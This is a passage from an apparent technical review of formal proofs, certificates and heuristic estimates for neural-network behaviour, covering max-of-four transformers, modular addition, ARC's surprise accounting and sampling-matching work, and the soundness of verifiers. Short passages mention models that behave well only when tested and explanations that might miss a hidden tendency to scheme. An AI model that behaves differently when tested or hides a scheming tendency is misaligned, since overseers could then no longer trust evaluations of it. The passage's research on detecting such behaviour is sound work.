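where $t$ is an input from the distribution $\mathcal D$, $l$ is its correct label and $\mathcal M$ is the network. If $f$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left side is the network's accuracy.

The proof combines a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number $b$ with a mathematical argument that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network and recording every step completes the proof. This record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure its tightness by dividing $b$ by the true accuracy.

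A program that always returns 0 as its lower bound on accuracy gives a valid proof that is very short but useless. A program that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but its proof is as long as any reasonable proof could be and requires no understanding of the network. An explanation is useful if it leads to a proof that is much shorter than this brute-force proof and gives a bound that is not much lower.

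Every explanation leaves something out, and the proof has to allow for it. The program first calculates limits on the size of the unexplained part, then assumes that this part takes the most harmful values within those limits. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. It is stricter than replacing the unexplained part with zeros or averages, which tests only one replacement. With this method, a wrong explanation can't lead to a false guarantee, because it makes the unexplained part larger and so lowers the bound.

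### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. They trained it 151 times from different random starting points. On all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, the average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

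The attention head gives each number in the sequence a share of its attention and adds up the numbers' contributions, weighted by those shares. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. Each number's contribution mainly raises that number's score as the answer. The head therefore attends to the largest number and copies it. For the sequence 5, 20, 12, 7, more than 99.9 per cent of the attention goes to 20.

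Near ties such as 19, 20, 19, 19 are harder. Here 20 gets 53 per cent of the attention and the three 19s share the other 47. A number's contribution raises its own score by about 21.7 more than it raises the others, so 20 leads 19 by only about 1.5. The last number also affects the scores directly, bypassing the head, typically by about 2.5. These figures are averages across networks and numbers. The direct effect rarely changes the answer in practice, but a proof has to rule out this possibility.

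### Using the mechanism to shorten the proof

The first shortcut uses only the structure of the network. Let $w_i$ be the attention that the $i$-th number attracts before the shares are scaled to add up to 1. Let $g_i$ be how far its contribution favours the right answer over some wrong one, and $d$ the direct effect of the last number. The right answer beats the wrong one if

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i}+d>0,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sum_i w_i\,(g_i+d)>0.$$

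In the second form, each number in the sequence adds a separate term. The sum for 5, 20, 12, 7 is therefore halfway between the sums for 5, 20, 5, 7 and 12, 20, 12, 7. If the network answers correctly on both of those sequences, it must also answer correctly on the original. The order of the numbers also has a small effect, which the proof covers by assuming the worst order.

It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It certifies an accuracy of 95.3 per cent on average.

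A language model's vocabulary might have 50,000 tokens, or about $10^{14}$ triples. Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every triple, which requires knowing what the trained network does. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so a proof can treat them as a group and assume that the most harmful one is present. It also finds the worst direct effect separately instead of computing it for each combination.

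Splitting a calculation in this way can make the bound much looser than necessary. Suppose one part contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y+z$, where $y$ is 0 or 10 and $z$ is $-0.1$ or $0.1$. The total is never below $-0.1$, but the separate minimums are 0 and $-10.1$, because they treat $y$ as 0 in one part and 10 in the other. Averaging the second part over $z$ gives $-y$, which can be moved into the first part. The first part is then always 0, the second is at least $-0.1$, and the bound is exact. This step raises the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof certifies from 35 to 70 per cent.

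Other proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the number attended to and hardly at all on the last number. The 64-by-64 table of attention scores is therefore close to *rank one*, meaning each entry is nearly the product of one value for its row and one for its column. The main component of the table is about 620 times as large as the next, so a proof can use the main component and bound the rest.

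Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The table gives average bounds for some of them.

| Proof | Certified accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ |
| Rank-one attention | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ |
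| Simplified attention and direct effect | 0.610 | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, with the leftover terms bounded crudely | 0.0000034 | $2^{22}$ |
| Quadratic, attention matrices never multiplied out | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ |

A bound of 0.0000034 corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These may be sequences in which the same number appears four times, since there are 64 of those and the networks copy the few smallest numbers unreliably.

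The published figure for brute force is probably too high. One run of this network takes about $2^{16}$ operations and there are $2^{24}$ sequences, so brute force should take about $2^{40}$ operations. The cubic proof would then be about 30,000 times shorter, rather than 4 million times.

### What the bounds are good for

Someone who only wants to know the accuracy of such a network would do better to sample. If the network answers 688 random sequences correctly, its accuracy is at least 99 per cent, at 99.9 per cent confidence. This test takes about 46 million operations, while the cubic proof takes 34 million and certifies 95.3 per cent. The proof has no sampling error and identifies sequences on which the network is certain to be right, but it leaves almost 800,000 uncertified.

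The proofs are more interesting as tests of the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them because one procedure measures both accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues support this by counting how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network fully if the explanation's structure were correct. Brute force leaves $2^{30}$, the cubic proof $2^{14}$ and the sub-cubic proofs $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$. The link between shorter proofs and fewer remaining numbers is partly automatic, because going through fewer cases reduces both the operations in the proof and the numbers left to measure.

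A comparison between networks is more convincing because it keeps the type of proof the same. The closer a network's attention table is to rank one, the higher the accuracy the rank-one proofs certify. In the clearest case, this closeness accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds. The parts of the proofs that were hard to shorten also tended to concern parts of the network that nobody understood. Gross and colleagues knew that the head copies numbers but not how its matrices do so, and they found no efficient way to bound the copying without multiplying those matrices out.

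### How small errors empty a bound

The attention table is the product of several matrices, each of which has a simple main component and a small remainder. Multiplying the matrices out shows that the remainders have almost no effect on the result. The quadratic proof is too short to include that multiplication. It uses only the size of each remainder, so it has to allow for the case where the remainders reinforce one another as much as possible. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

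Entry-by-entry worst-case bounds on error can become far too large after a few matrix multiplications. If we add 32 errors of size 1 with random signs, the total is typically about $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$, but in the worst case it is 32. Each multiplication of matrices 32 wide adds up 32 such terms, so the bound becomes too large by roughly another factor of 5.7. After three multiplications, it is about 180 times too large. For matrices 4,096 wide, the factor is 64 per multiplication, or about 260,000 after three and $10^{18}$ after ten. More careful bounds grow more slowly but usually take more computation.

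Greater width and greater depth therefore both make the problem worse. A bound is useful only while the limit on the error stays below the right answer's lead, and that lead doesn't grow nearly as fast. In a linear part of the network, one can multiply out the matrices, but this makes the proof longer. Between nonlinear layers this is impossible, because each layer's effect depends on the input.

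Better understanding would help if the leftover terms had some structure that kept them small. Gross and colleagues suspect that they often have none. The total error may stay small simply because the individual errors are unrelated, and there may be no short proof that it does.

### Addition on a clock

The largest-number network has only an attention head, whereas most transformers also have layers of nonlinear neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one such layer, made of ReLU neurons. The task is to add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so $40+30$ gives 11.

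These networks represent numbers as angles. For each of a few frequencies $k$, the score of a possible answer $c$ to $a+b$ includes a term proportional to $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is right. Earlier researchers had confirmed this by running the network on every pair of numbers, but hadn't explained how 512 ReLU neurons compute it. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral,

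$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{relu}\bigl[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\bigr]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron has its own angle $\phi$ and acts like one of the thin rectangles with which students estimate the area under a curve.

This explanation gives a short proof. The curve's slope never exceeds 2 in absolute value, so the error of each rectangle has a bound that depends only on the rectangle's width and position. Adding up these bounds takes one pass through the neurons and covers all 3,481 pairs at once. In the network studied most closely, the proven bounds on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency. A bound of 1 would be no better than assuming that the layer outputs 0.

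The actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05, so the limits are at least ten times too large. One reason is that errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, which the proof can't account for. The limits apply to each neuron's main frequency and to the layer's output, so they do not bound accuracy.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron's input had the same main frequency as its output. These 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total, and the integral described the neurons well for 295 of them. For those 295, the median limit was 47 per cent of the trivial limit.

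### Combining permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) obtains bounds on accuracy. The networks receive two permutations (ways of reordering five objects) and must output the permutation that results from applying both. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

Two earlier research groups had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both explanations. Many of the neurons work with a few points in space, such as five evenly spaced points on a four-dimensional sphere, and each permutation of the objects rearranges these points. In an ideal network built this way, the score of a possible answer depends only on how it differs from the right one. The right answer therefore has the same lead on every input, and a single run is enough to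 measure it.

The proof uses this in four steps:

1. Build the ideal network that the explanation describes.
2. Run it once to find the lead of the right answer.
3. For each input, bound how much of that lead the real network could lose.
4. Count the inputs on which the possible loss is smaller than the lead.

If the lead is 10 and the possible loss is below 10 on 14,000 of the 14,400 inputs, the certified accuracy is 97.2 per cent.

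Across 100 trained networks, the average bound was 50.4 per cent. It was at least 95 per cent for 45 of them and 0 for most of the others. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. This speed advantage should increase for larger groups of permutations, because even for the group tested, brute force in principle requires about 120 times as much work. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations, which groups the permutations into families called cosets, gave a bound of 0 per cent for every network.

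Wu and colleagues then examined the networks with poor bounds. In many, some of the points were missing from the calculation, or a value that should have been constant varied. The 55 networks left after excluding these had an average bound of 91.7 per cent. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the search for deviations started from the networks with poor bounds. But the poor bounds did reveal problems that the standard tests had missed. The coset explanation had passed experiments that alter parts of the network and observe the effect. When Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network for which the coset explanation can't be right, the results still supported it.

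They also warn that a poor bound does not necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves many choices, and an unnecessarily pessimistic one can ruin the bound. The coset explanation, for example, scores 0 but does describe real properties of individual neurons.

### Towards larger networks

People wrote all of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. The paper explores deriving the proof from a *sparse crosscoder*, an additional network trained to describe a model's activations using features that several layers share. If that works, the same procedure could produce proofs for many models. The procedure would not by itself prevent the leftover errors from compounding, which is a problem for handwritten proofs too.

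Other researchers have proved different properties of more realistic transformers. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) gives an algorithm that can prove that a text "overwhelms" a model, meaning that nothing added after it, up to a given length, changes the output. They tested it on a one-layer transformer with ReLU neurons and the normalisation steps that language models use. Such a proof shows that the model ignores part of its input but does not bound its accuracy. Certificates for small neighbourhoods of inputs, such as those of Hadad and colleagues for circuits or of Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) for attention in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do not bound accuracy either.

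### The case for estimates without guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, supported the work of Gross and colleagues but drew a pessimistic conclusion from it. In 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argued that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, even if they don't interact in any way that matters. A tight bound often requires proving that something has no hidden structure, which is notoriously hard. Nobody has proved, for example, that a tenth of the digits of $\pi$ are zeros.

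Most people would still estimate that a tenth of them are. ARC wants to use the same kind of reasoning for networks. In a *heuristic explanation*, researchers assume that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and make their best guess on that basis. The guess may change when someone finds more structure. Researchers who study circuits already reason like this. If one neuron detects curves and feeds another that does the same, they assume that no third neuron is cancelling the signal unless they have seen one.

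ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the largest-number network. It follows roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but estimates the leftover terms instead of assuming their worst-case values. The resulting accuracy estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

A heuristic explanation has neither a proof length nor a guaranteed bound, so ARC grades it by *surprise accounting* instead. This method adds the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning how many things in it just happened to work out, to the surprise that remains in the behaviour once we accept the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where an event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise.

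ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Both of its halves receive all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but its output is true for all 256 possible combinations of input values.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
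| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be true or false, so each of the 256 inputs contributes one bit. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR of two random values is true three quarters of the time, so each true output then contributes $\log_2(4/3)\approx0.415$ bits.

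The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to describe, one for each pair of matching positions. It makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of a true output to about 78 per cent. This hardly lowers the total, but the last step builds on it, using the seven pairs of AND and OR gates to establish that one half is the exact negation of the other. Either a statement or its negation must be true, so the output is always true and no surprise is left.

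All three explanations make the behaviour less surprising, but only the last proves that it always happens. The accounting can thus give partial credit to explanations that fall short of a proof. However, the numbers depend on which alternatives we consider possible. If nearly all such circuits ended in an OR, it would take much less than a bit to specify that this one does.

### Competing with random samples

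In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that a good enough explanation should let us estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. Sampling $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, so an estimate based on the explanation should have at most that error when given the same computing time.

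The estimate also has to be *mechanistic*. ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main rule is never to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 20 binary inputs, a heuristic explanation predicts an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we test. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, because it keeps the predicted average of 0 for the untested inputs unless there is a reason to expect them to behave like the tested ones. The rule is meant to guard against models that behave well only when tested.

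By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that match sampling for several problems with random components, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Its main result so far appears in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). A random MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain network of fully connected layers with random, untrained weights.

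The method describes the activations in each layer by their averages, variances, correlations and higher-order statistics of the same kind, called *cumulants*, and uses these to calculate the cumulants of the next layer. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output can be calculated as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$ without running the network. In theory, for layers $n$ neurons wide, the method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy.

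ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling did. It can also estimate the probability of events so rare that sampling would almost certainly miss them. With the computation needed for $N$ samples, its estimate for an event of probability $1/(100N)$ was sometimes within 30 per cent of the true value. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised the code for their hardware.

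A random network does nothing useful, so this result is only a starting point. Training can create the kind of higher-order relationships that the method ignores. In 2025, ARC made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In earlier experiments on small transformers, which Jacob Hilton describes in the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the network's internals could also beat plain sampling. In 2026, ARC announced a contest to improve the method for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

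No one has yet shown how to find the structure in a trained network and pass it to an estimator. In a 2026 overview of the agenda, an ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. ARC has also done little work on realistic inputs, such as questions people ask a chatbot.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10 per cent.

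### What a proof still offers

A heuristic estimate can be wrong by any amount, and the person relying on it may have no way to tell. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, far too low to measure by sampling. But if they always occur together, it is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. In that case, an estimate that assumes independence would be far too low, whereas a proof that doesn't account for the correlation would still give a valid bound, though a weaker one.

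ARC hopes that a thorough search will find any connection that matters. But most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that no efficient analysis can reveal more than its inputs and outputs, and the same could apply to a network's weights. ARC therefore plans to record structure while training creates it. A developer may be able to do this, but an auditor who receives only the finished network can't. Scrambled weights would also be a problem for compact proofs, but only by making the proof long or its bound weak.

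Such an auditor would also have to trust the explanation. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check that the explanation is true, and aims for accuracy on average over the randomness of training. A heuristic explanation is therefore not a certificate that someone else can check to get a guarantee about a particular network. With a compact proof, the explanation can come from anyone, including a developer with a reason to mislead.

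*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique of the programme, raises the further difficulty that an explanation could leave out a hidden tendency to scheme. An explanation has limited space, and the search for it favours whatever accounts for the model's performance, to which such a tendency might contribute nothing.

ARC can answer that a lower bound of 0 on accuracy guarantees nothing, and that it may be impossible to prove a better one for a large network. Gross and colleagues partly agree, since they suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones to get around compounding errors. Another option is to train the network further so that it matches the explanation more closely, which would leave a smaller difference for the proof to bound.

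A developer can also use both approaches on the same network. For the largest-number task, they could report a proven minimum accuracy of 70 per cent alongside a heuristic estimate close to the true 99.9 per cent. Any accuracy claimed above 70 per cent would depend on the assumption that the leftover errors don't reinforce one another, so a cautious user would know how much of the claim is unproven.

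## Checking a certificate before relying on it

A valid certificate can still be useless if the claim it proves is much weaker than the reader assumes. A certificate can also be false if the verifier has a bug or the deployed model differs from the verified one. The reader can check for most of these problems without repeating the proof.

### Valid proofs of weak claims

A reader can test whether the domain is too small by trying to name a realistic input in it other than the original. Certificates with a radius of 0.001 for photographs fail this test, because no other standard image file lies that close. Language models have a similar problem with *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Zhang and colleagues certify the behaviour of attention heads in GPT-2 when every number in the embeddings can change by up to a given radius. By their calibration, radii of 0.001 to 0.002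 are 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so the domain almost certainly contains no other sentence.

Larger domains are possible for small models. In BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues used a domain spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual one. On this domain, they could certify which token gets the most attention in 43 to 57 per cent of cases for one attention head and in 0 to 57 per cent for another, although the two heads had previously looked equally stable.

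A tolerance is too wide if a circuit can stay within it and still choose a different class from the network. If every score of the circuit is within $\delta$ of the network's, the top class's lead over the runner-up can shrink by up to $2\delta$, so the circuit is certain to choose the same class only where the network's lead is above $2\delta$. Hadad and colleagues use a tolerance of 5 on traffic signs. To guarantee the same class, the network's lead would have to exceed 10, and the certificate would have to cover every class's score, which theirs does not. Users can measure the lead on a sample of inputs to see how often it is large enough.

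An even better check is to have the verifier prove that the circuit and the network choose the same class. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification questions, gained support for claims about several networks only in 2026.

Another quick test is to try to certify the empty explanation. If it also passes, the domain and tolerance together are too lax to show that any component matters.

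The units of an explanation can also be too coarse. In a network whose layers form a single chain, a circuit made of whole layers normally has to keep all of them, so a certificate that no smaller circuit exists would be correct but uninformative. Attention heads are finer units, but a single head in GPT-2 Small has about 197,000 weights, so naming the head leaves most of what it does unexplained. A reader can test for coarseness by splitting each unit into smaller parts and seeing how many of them the verifier can remove.

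Even a meaningful certificate can lead to the wrong conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained a tiny model with two heads to find a repeated token. At one radius, they certified a stable focus for one head in 97 per cent of cases and for the other in 72 per cent. The model could do without the more stable head, because the task requires attention that changes with the input.

### Several circuits that all pass

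In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates and found 25 interpretations that fit the activations exactly.

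Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive or. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. They found 159 ways, including some for each algorithm, to match the steps to groups of neurons so that changing a step had exactly the same effect as changing the matching neurons.

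Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and assumptions allow only one value. The usual criteria for circuits do not make an explanation identifiable in this sense. The figure of 85 probably overstates the disagreement, since some of the circuits may be others with unnecessary parts added. In the six-node network of Hadad and colleagues, for example, only five of the 16 faithful circuits are subset-minimal, but no node belongs to all five.

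One can test for rival circuits by forbidding one component of the certified circuit and searching again. In the six-node network, forbidding $v_1$ leads to circuits such as $\{v_2,v_4\}$. Only removing $v_1$ from the whole network and checking whether the rest still works would miss these circuits. The rest doesn't work, which wrongly suggests that every faithful circuit needs $v_1$. This shortcut does work for sufficient reasons, because the test for them is monotone.

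Any faithful circuit can be used to predict the network's output within the domain, even if others exist. But an auditor who wants to monitor a behaviour by watching one circuit needs to know whether another circuit could also produce it.

### False proofs

In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every claim in a set about small vision transformers. These results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. The competition normally detects errors by comparing different tools' results, but no other tool had found a counterexample to any of these claims.

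Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with known counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs and to classify everything else nearby correctly. They kept only the counterexamples that strong adversarial attacks couldn't find, which left 206 across 26 networks. Any proof that a network's prediction stays the same throughout a region containing one of these counterexamples must be false.

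α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Hadad and colleagues use, "proved" 10 of the 206 false claims in one of its modes. So did another verifier, NeuralSAT. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29. Two other tools, PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou, made no such errors, although neither could handle the transformers.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a shared library, auto_LiRPA, which handled *average pooling* incorrectly. This operation slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. The developers have since fixed the bug, but older certificates for networks with such layers need checking again. This case shows that a second verifier is a useful check only if it doesn't share the relevant code with the first.

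The competition now includes tests of this kind. In the version described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every claim in the SoundnessBench set is false. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once and NeuralSAT 94 times. These figures count false proofs and faulty counterexamples together.

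The competition may also miss some false proofs, because it penalises a proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a claim holds when a search of sampled inputs finds no violation, and its developer calls these answers unsound. On a set of image generators, SobolBox received credit for nine "proofs", one more than any other tool, and nobody had refuted the ninth.

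Some published certificates also contain an estimate where a proof needs a bound. Beyond the first layer of GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues approximate the network by a linear function, estimate the error by sampling and multiply that estimate by a safety factor of 2. They describe the results as sound, but they don't prove that the factor is large enough. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, which is encouraging but doesn't replace a proof. The paper also gives a formula for a rigorous bound, but on a small test model that bound was at least 75 times the sampled estimate, so relying on it would probably leave few certificates for deeper layers.

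### Rounding and changed models

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Subtracting 100 million afterwards gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Two devices that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore give different results when a decision is close.

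Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated limits. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could therefore prove a claim while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has to lie exactly within the domain, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the claim only after allowing an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that proved the claim. The organisers acknowledge that their own run also involves rounding, so some borderline cases have no definitive answer.

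A user can guard against rounding errors by asking for a proven margin, for example that the predicted class always leads by at least 0.001. The margin must be larger than the possible rounding error on the device that will run the network. Some tools account for rounding themselves. PyRAT's developers say it does so when it runs on a CPU rather than a GPU.

The deployed model may also differ in larger ways. Developers often round a network's weights to save memory, or train it further after an audit, and either change produces a different function. Sometimes the verified network was a simplified version of the deployed one from the start. For the competition, researchers replaced the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network, and used a single network in place of a tree of networks that looks up database entries.

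The first check is to compare digital fingerprints of the weights and of the code that prepares the inputs with those of the certified versions. If the weights differ, the certificate doesn't automatically apply to the new model. But if a verifier can prove that the two models' scores differ by at most $\eta$ throughout the domain, a circuit certified to within $\delta$ of the old model is within $\delta+\eta$ of the new one.

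### Proofs that a small program can check

A reported counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Some verifiers can also output a proof that no counterexample exists, which a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how to produce such proofs with a verifier that splits a problem into cases.

Take the earlier example in which the predicted class leads by $0.1+\mathrm{relu}(t)-\mathrm{relu}(t)$. Call the lead $m$ and the outputs of the two neurons $a$ and $b$. A counterexample would need $m\le0$. In the case $t\ge0$, the network satisfies

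$$m-a+b=0.1,\qquad a-t=0,\qquad t-b=0.$$

Adding the three equations gives $m=0.1$, which rules out a counterexample. In the case $t<0$, the last two equations become $a=0$ and $b=0$. Adding the first of these and subtracting the second gives $m=0.1$ again.

The proof is a tree with one branch for each case, and each branch ends in a list of multipliers. Here the lists are $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility. Then, for each branch, it multiplies the equations by the listed numbers, adds them up and looks for a contradiction. A version of the Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints in a branch contradict one another. Checking the multipliers takes only simple arithmetic without division, which reduces rounding problems, even though finding them may take a sophisticated solver. Verifiers also derive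 tighter limits on individual neurons, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains how the proof includes multipliers for these too.

The checker could also have bugs, but it is small enough to verify. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker written in Imandra, a system for proving programs correct.

The main difficulty is the size of the proof. Every case needs its own branch, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that recording a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks. No method can keep every proof short unless NP equals coNP.

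A failed check does not show that the claim is false, because the verifier may have reached a correct conclusion but recorded a flawed proof. Even if the check succeeds, the deployed model may differ from the one in the proof. Zhou and colleagues add that proof production works only for particular verifiers, so most tools still need testing. The competition doesn't yet require checkable proofs, but its organisers call this a long-term goal.

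The case for requiring checkable proofs is getting stronger. The runner-up in the 2026 verification competition was Vibecheck, a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. With a checkable proof, users don't have to trust the verifier's code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

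### How large the verified networks are

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers set during training). But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because the number of inputs that can vary also matters. In some of the 18 questions about VGG-16, only one pixel can change. The table gives results for α,β-CROWN. A question counts as settled if the tool found a proof or a counterexample.

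| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

For the small image classifiers, 127 of the 152 answers were counterexamples. For the networks in the last row, the limit was 100 seconds per question. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these questions and left out images for which a simpler method could already prove the claim. An explanation needs many such answers. Testing 784 pixels one at a time, at 100 seconds each, would take almost 22 hours.

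The two transformers that classify images in the competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. GPT-2 Small has about 1,600 times as many parameters, and the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model from 2024, has 405 billion, more than five million times as many. Some of the image generators in the table also contain transformers and have more parameters than the two classifiers, but only five of their inputs vary.

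Zhang and colleagues go further by asking narrower questions. In the second layer of GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, they report certifying which token a head attends to most in 41 per cent of cases, taking about 45 minutes per input. Attacks failed to change the answer in 91 per cent of cases, so many of the uncertified cases may be stable too. They also certified GPT-2 Small's choice of next token for 45 of 50 inputs when comparing only the 20 most likely tokens, but for only 20 of 50 when comparing the whole vocabulary. All of these results depend on the sampled error estimate.

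### Coverage scores for large language models

For larger models, interpretability tools report scores instead of proofs. Many of these tools describe a model using a replacement network, whose units are called features. Common scores measure how accurately the replacement reproduces the model's activations and how well a feature's written label predicts when the feature is active.

Researchers at Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs* in 2025 to show how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. The replacement network never matches the model exactly, so the graph includes *error nodes* to make up the difference. If the model's activation is 5.0 and the replacement gives 4.2, an error node supplies the missing 0.8. The graph therefore reproduces the model's output on that prompt by construction, however poor the replacement is. The error could be much larger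 on another prompt.

A *completeness score* measures how much of the influence in such a graph comes from features and input tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The score helps compare graphs, but a high score does not bound the effect of the errors. Suppose the features add 4 to an answer's score and subtract 4 from it, while the error nodes add 2. The features account for 8 of the 10 units of influence, or 80 per cent, but their contributions cancel, so the net effect of 2 comes entirely from the errors.

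Ladner and Althoff tested how stable the features are when the wording changes. They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change, in the layer where the overlap was smallest. For a replacement network on the open-weight model Gemma 2 2B, about 15 of the 20 stayed the same when a synonym replaced one word, and only about 10 did when another model rephrased the sentence. For GPT-2, the figures were about 8 and 2. The true worst case could be lower, since their search for bad cases may have missed it.

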